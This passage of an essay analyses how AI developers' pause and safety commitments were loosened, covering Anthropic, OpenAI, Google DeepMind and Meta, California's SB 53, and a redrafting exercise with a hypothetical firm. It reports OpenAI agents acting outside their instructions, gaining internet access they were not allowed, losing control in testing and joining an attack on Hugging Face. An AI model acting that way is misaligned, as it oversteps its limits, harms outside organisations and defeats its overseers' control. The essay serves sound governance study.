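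People relied on the promise. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He cannot easily take credit for the practice and also treat it as provisional.

GovAI's assessment of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was mixed, and there is a good case for that view. The public now gets regular reports on the company's overall risk, and outsiders can sometimes see the unredacted versions. Supporters of the change say this helps build a system of independent auditing, which a pause by one company would not do. If Anthropic argues that going ahead is acceptable because rivals pose similar risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. However, these measures do not replace a rule that would stop a training run.

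Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment mostly meets the test for erosion. The original reason for the commitment was that a model without adequate safeguards could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic still believes that. But it came to expect less help from governments, which had turned towards competitiveness and growth. That shift may make the promise unwise, but it does not make the models safer.

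### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Nine months later, Anthropic reached the threshold for automated AI research in its new policy. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is helping to double the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of normal progress into one. For example, if computing power and better methods would each normally make AI three times as effective in a year, together they would make it 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective, and at double the pace it would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

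The definition of the threshold changed several times. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that progress must be speeding up. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI restored the old pace, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been otherwise, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic specified this because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and a steady pace wouldn't indicate that. This is reasonable, but it also made the threshold harder to reach when the company was close to it.

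How close Anthropic had come to the threshold was disputed. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the unredacted report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers on both sides thought it probably had not.

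METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

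Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market flotation. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors were the first to learn of the decision, possibly because securities law gives companies strong reasons to tell them about such things.

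The declaration fits the argument about temptation quite well. Anthropic announced a threshold on uncertain evidence, before any single model had met it, and when doing so required little of the company. Under its current policy, the company responds with plans for better security research, fuller records of AI development and tests of Claude's behaviour. Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required security beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of it without the required safeguards. It would probably have had to stop or use its escape clause.

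### Anthropic slows down by choice

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models. It would start in January at the earliest instead of November. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly meant to improve the models' alignment and the protection of their weights, and no security incident had prompted it, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

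Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. If a new model made research 50% faster, Anthropic would lose about a week's worth of work at the old speed by waiting.

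Anthropic delayed training by six weeks to improve its safeguards soon after reaching a dangerous capability, which is very close to what the abandoned promise would have required. Six weeks is a substantial concession if the company leads by only a few months. The difference is that Anthropic decides how long the delay lasts. It has promised to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has published no standard of security or alignment that outsiders could use to judge whether it should.

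The delay also weakens Anthropic's case for dropping the promise. The company had argued that a developer that stops while others continue might lose its influence, and Amodei still calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable". But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, even though it was slowing down alone. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a year-long pause.

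Nolan also notes that the announcement came as people in the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest allies, were increasingly criticising the company. This criticism may have partly replaced the written promise as a restraint on Anthropic.

### OpenAI's framework and its rival clause

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI would rate the risk from its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI promised not to release a model still rated high or critical after safeguards, and to stop developing one still rated critical.

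In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework around two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needed them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what the Critical safeguards should be, so the framework required it to halt further development if a model reached that level, until it had.

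The rewrite also allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

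These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024, but the third is weaker than it looks because it encourages the marginal-risk reasoning that Bengio and colleagues warned about. In theory, the two companies could take turns citing each other to justify lowering their own standards a little further each time.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's own model, rather than a rival's, tested the framework. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 stayed below the Critical level for hacking, but in August OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. The company announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and began to rewrite the framework.

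Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads "could not rule out". If a possible Critical model counts as Critical, the framework called for a halt to further development, and OpenAI stopped only part of it for two weeks. If the threshold applies only once the company is sure, OpenAI did more than it had to. The second reading makes little sense for a rule about catastrophic risks, because certainty may come too late. OpenAI therefore only partly kept its commitment, though it did make a real sacrifice by stopping some training, which no frontier developer had publicly done under such a framework before.

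A broader pause followed a month later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models had gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI gives the dates in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. In late September Reuters reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

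By then OpenAI had changed its practices. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It now writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

These measures guard better against a model that acts outside its instructions during training than against the danger the Critical level was meant to capture. A model that can break into well-defended systems is also dangerous when a paying customer uses it. A safety case can cover that danger, but its value depends on who judges the argument and how sceptical they are. Replacing a fixed requirement to halt with an argument for going ahead gives the company more discretion, even if making the argument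 also forces the company to think harder.

Incidents seem to have mattered more than the threshold. Several OpenAI agents had acted outside their instructions in the spring, some on other organisations' systems, and by mid-October the company had published 19 such cases. The wider of the two pauses came directly after an incident, and the partial one came after an evaluation that suggested a dangerous capability. A test result is easier to dispute than an accident, which shows that something has already gone wrong. NASA similarly grounded the shuttle for a cracked fuel duct but kept flying it with damaged seals.

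The effect of public exposure is harder to separate from that of the incidents themselves. Some of those affected learned of the problems only months later and complained loudly, and the press reported the shelved release before OpenAI had explained it. The government's export controls on Anthropic's models in June had also shown that it could shut down a developer's product in an evening. This gave OpenAI reasons to be seen acting. But OpenAI presumably also wanted to stop its models from escaping its control whether or not the public was watching, and it knew about the spring's incidents before the public did.

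### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, came close to a pause commitment but allowed the company to comply without pausing. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other measures, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching the dangerous capability without safeguards.

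Google's second version, from February 2025, presented the safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Google took much the same position a year before Anthropic did in its version 3.0, but drew far less criticism, perhaps partly because it had promised less to begin with.

Google DeepMind may soon face a test like Anthropic's. The day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google attributed the leap in its latest Gemini model to self-improvement, according to Constantin. Google DeepMind's framework treats the acceleration of AI research as a dangerous capability, but Zhu found that the wording has become vaguer.

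Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, was the bluntest of the four. If a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop development. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta described. If a competitor's model could already guide a novice through making a pathogen, a Meta model that could do the same would not be unique, and development could go on. The definition therefore let Meta match a rival's dangerous capabilities without a separate escape clause. The framework also limited security for a critical model to what was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

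The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 index that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 it gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence. It therefore has every reason to notice a retreat from pause pledges and to judge it harshly. But anyone can compare the old and new wording of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commitments and see that the promise to pause became easier to escape. The finding fits Meta's 2025 framework less well, because that text had its exception from the start. The index also came out before the pauses later in the year, so it does not reflect them.

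The frameworks differ more in tone than in effect. The table compares the conditions under which each company's written policy would require it to stop.

| Company | Would have to stop | Unless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | if safeguards were not ready for the next safety level | a reckless actor such as a rogue state created an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | if it had a clear lead or all its competitors had strong safeguards | neither was true |
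| OpenAI, April 2025 | if a model reached the Critical level before safeguards existed | a rival's release led it to adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | if a model came near a dangerous capability unprotected | other developers did not adopt similar rules |
| Meta, February 2025 | if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk | other tools already made the same harm possible |

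All the exceptions in the table but Anthropic's first depend, directly or indirectly, on what other developers have done, as one would expect under competitive pressure. A single careless company could therefore release several others from their promises at once.

### Slowing down together

Developers concluded that they could not promise to stop alone, and began to call for everyone to slow down. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each company would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis concluding that both the United States and China would have to take part.

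The hard part of a joint pause is verifying it. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever quietly carried on could take the lead. If six developers agree to pause and each is 95% sure that any given one of the others will comply, each still faces about a 23% chance that at least one is cheating, assuming they decide independently. That doubt alone may be enough to make a nervous developer carry on in secret.

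Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for the others. If each of four companies promises to pause once the other three have paused, all four can continue developing AI indefinitely without breaking their promises. The promises become useful only when someone sets a date for the pause, or when an authority that all four accept tells them to pause.

Amodei proposes legislation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he asked for mandatory tests of advanced models. In the autumn he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry jointly controlling the pace of AI, and safety talks with China alongside continued export controls. His November essay turned these proposals into five principles for an American law, including a speed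 limit on AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to control the pace of frontier AI development.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's first prospectus in October as ruling out acting alone on other measures. He also read it as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not build such AI. A company that tells investors this and then asks Congress to limit the pace of the same technology may be sincere, but it would need the law to restrain its rivals before it could restrain itself for long without falling behind.

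The six-week delay went further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus had suggested, so a developer can evidently do something on its own. Anthropic still describes its 14-day wait as an experiment. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists the July version as current. The written policy does not yet include the wait or the delay, so Anthropic can end both without amending it.

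## How to design a restriction that lasts

A restriction is more likely to last if its design reduces the pressures to loosen it. Putting it in writing is not enough. Anthropic's pause commitment was in writing for more than two years before the company dropped it.

| Why the rule loosens | Design | Has anyone tried it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stated reason was the tool's weakness, and the tool improved | State the harm to prevent | Yes, in the courts |
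| Nobody said what would justify a change | Write the conditions in advance, and say who must prove them | Yes, in Italy's block of ChatGPT |
| Whoever made the rule can change it overnight | Require notice, published reasons and outside approval | Published reasons, yes; long notice for AI developers, only proposed |
| The people who decide gain from use | Give the decision to someone else | Yes, in the courts; only partly at AI developers |
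| The rule forbids useful, low-risk work | Allow uses that are easy to undo | Yes, at QEMU since December 2026 |
| Rivals don't keep the rule | Use reciprocal promises or law | Both exist, but neither yet requires a general pause |
| Nobody notices breaches | Measure compliance | Partly, and mostly by self-report |
| Safeguards aren't ready when the rule starts to bind | Prepare them early | Yes, for Anthropic's filters |

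### If-then commitments and their author's second thoughts

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it a year later in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or development if it needs more time to prepare them.

In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to guide an attacker through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker has a degree but no relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. With the model's help, the attacker would have, say, a better than one in ten chance of success. A developer with such a model may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined attacker from getting this help. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would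 be very unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't even keep the model.

People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule. Those who expect it soon get safeguards, and those who doubt it will ever come expect the rule to require little more than some tests. The 14-day embryo limit rested on a similar bargain. In both cases, the weakness is that people who accepted the rule when they thought it would never affect them have a reason to reopen it once it does.

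Karnofsky did not think voluntary promises would be enough. He expected outside auditors and regulation to follow, and suggested that early promises include escape clauses for when a developer without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. By December 2024, he was arguing in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that early release and repeated improvement might be the best way to reduce risk quickly enough.

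Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy that removed the company's pause commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he still believes that public commitments can push a company to act, but finds binding ones harder to get right than he had thought. His best example of success is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers had to develop filters, engineers had to run them cheaply, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. He doubts that so many departments would have cooperated without something like the policy.

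Most people understood the next safety level to require protection against thieves backed by a government. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve this in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff lost their sense of urgency. They could try long shots or improve security a little at a time and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky concludes that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as a runner may go faster chasing a personal record than a world record.

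Karnofsky is one insider describing one company, and he is defending a change he pushed for. Whether a goal is achievable also depends on how much a company is willing to spend or delay, so a company that sets its own goals can call those that take a lot of money or time unrealistic. Karnofsky adds that a voluntary pause was never one of his core goals, but readers could easily have thought it was, since his 2024 definition of an if-then commitment includes the promise to delay.

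### Stating the harm and the way out

A law firm that bans chatbots because they invent cases has to reconsider the ban whenever chatbots improve. A court can avoid this problem by requiring lawyers to check every citation, because that rule is written around the harm and applies to any tool. The drawback is that a court usually punishes a false citation after someone has filed it. A rule against a harm nobody can undo, such as the release of a pathogen, has to take effect earlier, when a model becomes capable of helping, but its stated reason should still be to prevent deaths.

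A restriction also needs clear conditions for ending it. Italy's data-protection authority published what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return, so anyone could compare OpenAI's changes with the conditions. Stack Overflow has never said what error rate would end its ban on AI-generated answers.

The conditions should specify who has to prove they are met, because the evidence may stay unclear for a long time. Karnofsky writes that nine months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If critics had needed to prove the danger, the model could have gone without those safeguards that whole time.

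OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. This approach is cautious, but that statement describes past practice and doesn't commit OpenAI to doing the same next time.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer leads to false alarms. Conditions can also go out of date, and Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests then in use might look ill-conceived within a year or two. A sensible compromise is to keep the definition of the harm and the burden of proof fixed but let the tests change.

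### Slowing the change and moving the decision

Anthropic narrowed its security requirements in May 2025, eight days before it released a model under them. A 90-day notice rule would have required it to either make its case 82 days earlier or delay the release by as long. Kydland and Prescott recommended such delays to make rules harder to change. Embryo research provides some evidence for this approach, since laws on it changed much more slowly than a professional society's guidelines.

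Developers should have to give advance notice only when they loosen a rule, so that they can tighten one at once. Publishing the reasons for a change also helps, but Zhu's study of safety frameworks found that readers could not identify most changes from the developers' own accounts. Developers should also publish a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text.

Delay makes it harder to correct honest mistakes. Karnofsky thinks it should be hard for a company to weaken a good policy without a sound reason, but that the company should be free to fix a bad one. A fixed notice period delays both kinds of change, but an outside body could waive it for a genuine correction.

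The body that approves changes to a restriction shouldn't gain from them, just as judges gain nothing when lawyers skip their checks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust must also approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. Though these reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, they can only publish criticism and have no power to stop a release.

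GovAI suggests some easy improvements, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability, or promising a minimum budget for safety goals. A board is responsible for the company's finances, so its approval is a weaker check than an outsider's. But outsiders depend on the company for information, as NASA's senior reviewers depended on project engineers, and they may be too cautious because delays don't hurt them.

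### Making the promise cheaper to keep

QEMU now accepts some AI-written code, starting with smaller changes that would be easy to remove. People who can use AI for harmless chores have less reason to break the rule or campaign against it. Anthropic similarly exempts trusted users, such as biologists, from some of its filters.

The danger is that exceptions accumulate. Anthropic has a modest check on this, because it published a report explaining why its safeguards were adequate. When staff consider another exception, Karnofsky writes, someone often points out that they will have to explain it in the next update. This check takes little effort and still lets the company make exceptions.

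Preparing safeguards early makes the promise cheaper to keep when a developer is most tempted to break it. Suppose filters take six months to build and cost $10 million, and each month of delay costs the developer $50 million. If the developer starts building them only when tests find the dangerous capability, the delay costs $300 million. Starting five months earlier cuts that to $50 million. Even if there is only a 50% chance that the model will need the filters, starting early saves an average of $125 million in delay costs and wastes an average of $5 million on unnecessary filters.

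Early preparation works only for safeguards that people know how to build. RAND, a research organisation, considers its highest level of security for model weights currently impossible, and thinks developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Early preparation can also focus on the wrong safeguards. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic concentrated on protecting its weights and neglected duller work that would have made the whole company more secure.

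### Promises that depend on rivals

In its policy, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could adopt it at similar or lower cost. GovAI would like other companies to make the same promise, since one developer's improvement could then spread to all of them. But the promise doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything, and it excludes safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival, which competition makes hardest to adopt.

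The starting point of a conditional promise matters as much as its conditions. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them in response to rivals, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and may have to raise them. Companies usually know little about each other's safeguards, and when the evidence is unclear, Anthropic's safeguards stay at their starting level, which is now lower.

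*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* extends if-then commitments to governments. Countries would agree in advance on what to do if AI reached dangerous capabilities, and each would have a reason to check that the others complied. Nobody has tried this, and finding a hidden training run would be much harder than agreeing to check for one.

### What the law requires of a safety framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers catastrophic risks, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A risk counts only if the model contributes to it in one of a few ways,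 such as by giving expert help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

A developer must review its framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on such incidents if they report violations or serious dangers (Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

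According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law lets companies design their own safeguards because they know the technology best, and gives the government the information it needs to check them. A company may therefore still weaken its framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of an update. Such a duty makes weakening visible, but the public may not learn of it until a month after it takes effect.

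Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises separate from the document they write to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) presents the Frontier Governance Framework as its way of complying with the law and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. If the law covers only the compliance document, a company could weaken its main safety policy without changing the text it is legally required to follow, though a court might not accept that division.

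New York (in its RAISE Act) and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European Union's code of practice gives developers a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. To follow the code, OpenAI publishes a summary of its framework, assesses the framework at least once a year and promises a plan to fix any failure to follow the framework. It must also reconsider a model's risk report if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. OpenAI promises to keep the framework "state-of-the-art", which might do more than disclosure alone to stop the company from weakening it. But if all the leading developers weakened their frameworks together, the state of the art could decline too.

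### Enforcement and the problem of self-reports

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI's framework commits it to rating each new model from one to three in four areas of risk, including loss of control. OpenAI had published no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview or GPT-6 Astra. The company said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its tests under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. Because OpenAI had written down a specific procedure, outsiders could at least check whether it had published the ratings.

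When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on older laws. The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were strictly controlled while failing to follow its own policies.

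If the court agrees, a published safety promise could have legal force as a statement to customers, even where SB 53 doesn't apply. The unfair-competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts very many violations. The state also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter much more. But companies might respond by promising less.

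*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls its failure to cover the attack a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has already lost trust through its own failure may gain from a law that also binds its rivals.

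The lawsuit also shows that self-reporting may reveal little. OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. These are one side's claims, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident.

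Anthropic has agreed to an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers procedure, so the company could pass by publishing every risk report on time, even if the reports were badly wrong. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblowers' reports (ZwillGen). The summaries will be anonymous, so they may show that incidents are increasing but not which company is responsible.

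### Redrafting a weak promise

Suppose a developer called Northmoor makes this promise: "If a model reaches dangerous capabilities in biology, we will apply appropriate safeguards before release. We will update this policy as the science develops."

First, a rival releases an equally capable model with no filters. Northmoor decides that strong filters are no longer "appropriate", because attackers can use the rival's model anyway. It releases its own model with light filters and doesn't have to change the wording of its promise.

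Suppose instead that the test result is ambiguous. Northmoor asks 40 novices to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a pathogen. Seven of the 20 with access to the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 46. Northmoor announces that it has no proof of a dangerous capability and releases the model.

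A bank offers $200 million if the model is ready this quarter, but the filters need two more months. The head of sales sits on the committee that decides, and it finds the existing filters appropriate.

Northmoor can claim to have kept its promise each time. It tries again with a stricter version:

- The purpose is to stop the model from helping novices cause mass deaths, whatever rivals have released.
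- A model counts as dangerous unless the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect on novices' success is below 15 percentage points.
- Northmoor will not release a dangerous model to the public until outside testers have spent 1,000 hours on its filters without finding a reliable way round them.
- Three outsiders with no financial stake in Northmoor decide whether it has met these conditions. They must also approve any loosening, which takes effect 90 days after Northmoor publishes it.
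- In the meantime, Northmoor may supply vetted customers whose use it can monitor and cut off.
- The panel may grant a 60-day exception because of a rival, but only if Northmoor shows that its own release would reduce the total harm.

When the rival releases its model, Northmoor asks for an exception. It can't show that giving attackers a second unfiltered model would reduce harm, so the panel refuses. Northmoor keeps its promise but loses customers until its filters are ready.

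The model now counts as dangerous after the ambiguous result, because the interval extends far above 15 percentage points. Northmoor can pay for a larger trial. If the model makes no difference and 15% of novices succeed either way, it would have about an 84% chance of passing a trial with 100 people in each group, so roughly one harmless model in six would still face restrictions.

The bank can have the model this quarter as a vetted customer, so Northmoor probably keeps the contract. If the customer were a phone company that wanted to offer the model to millions of anonymous users, Northmoor would have to wait, and nobody on the panel would lose a bonus because of the delay.

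Even under the new version, Northmoor's owners could dissolve the panel, regardless of the policy's rules on panel approval. Staff and customers would probably notice, but only a law or an enforceable contract could stop the owners.

### When a firm promise does harm

Critics object that strict commitments can do harm. Karnofsky argues that a burdensome rule with little benefit takes safety staff away from more important work, encourages people to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and may turn others against safety measures altogether. Letting an outside panel change a rule's tests but not its purpose addresses part of this objection, but it doesn't help if the purpose was a mistake or the panel understands the technology poorly.

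Strict rules can also reward a company for not looking for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a pause, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. Northmoor's redraft counts an untested model as dangerous, which removes much of the benefit of not testing. The company would still have a reason to choose an easy test or recruit unpromising novices, so the panel would need to approve the trial's design before it began.

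The hardest objection to answer is that strict promises put careful developers at a disadvantage. A company that keeps its promise loses customers, money and perhaps influence to a company that never made one. Karnofsky answered in 2024 that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

But in 2026 he observed that governments are much more willing to require what companies already do. SB 53, for example, requires the kind of frameworks that leading developers had already published, but no particular safeguard and no pause. If governments wait for companies to pause voluntarily, and companies wait for governments to make their rivals pause too, neither may act. Governments don't always wait, though. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off two of its models, even though no developer had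 volunteered to withdraw a released model over a jailbreak.
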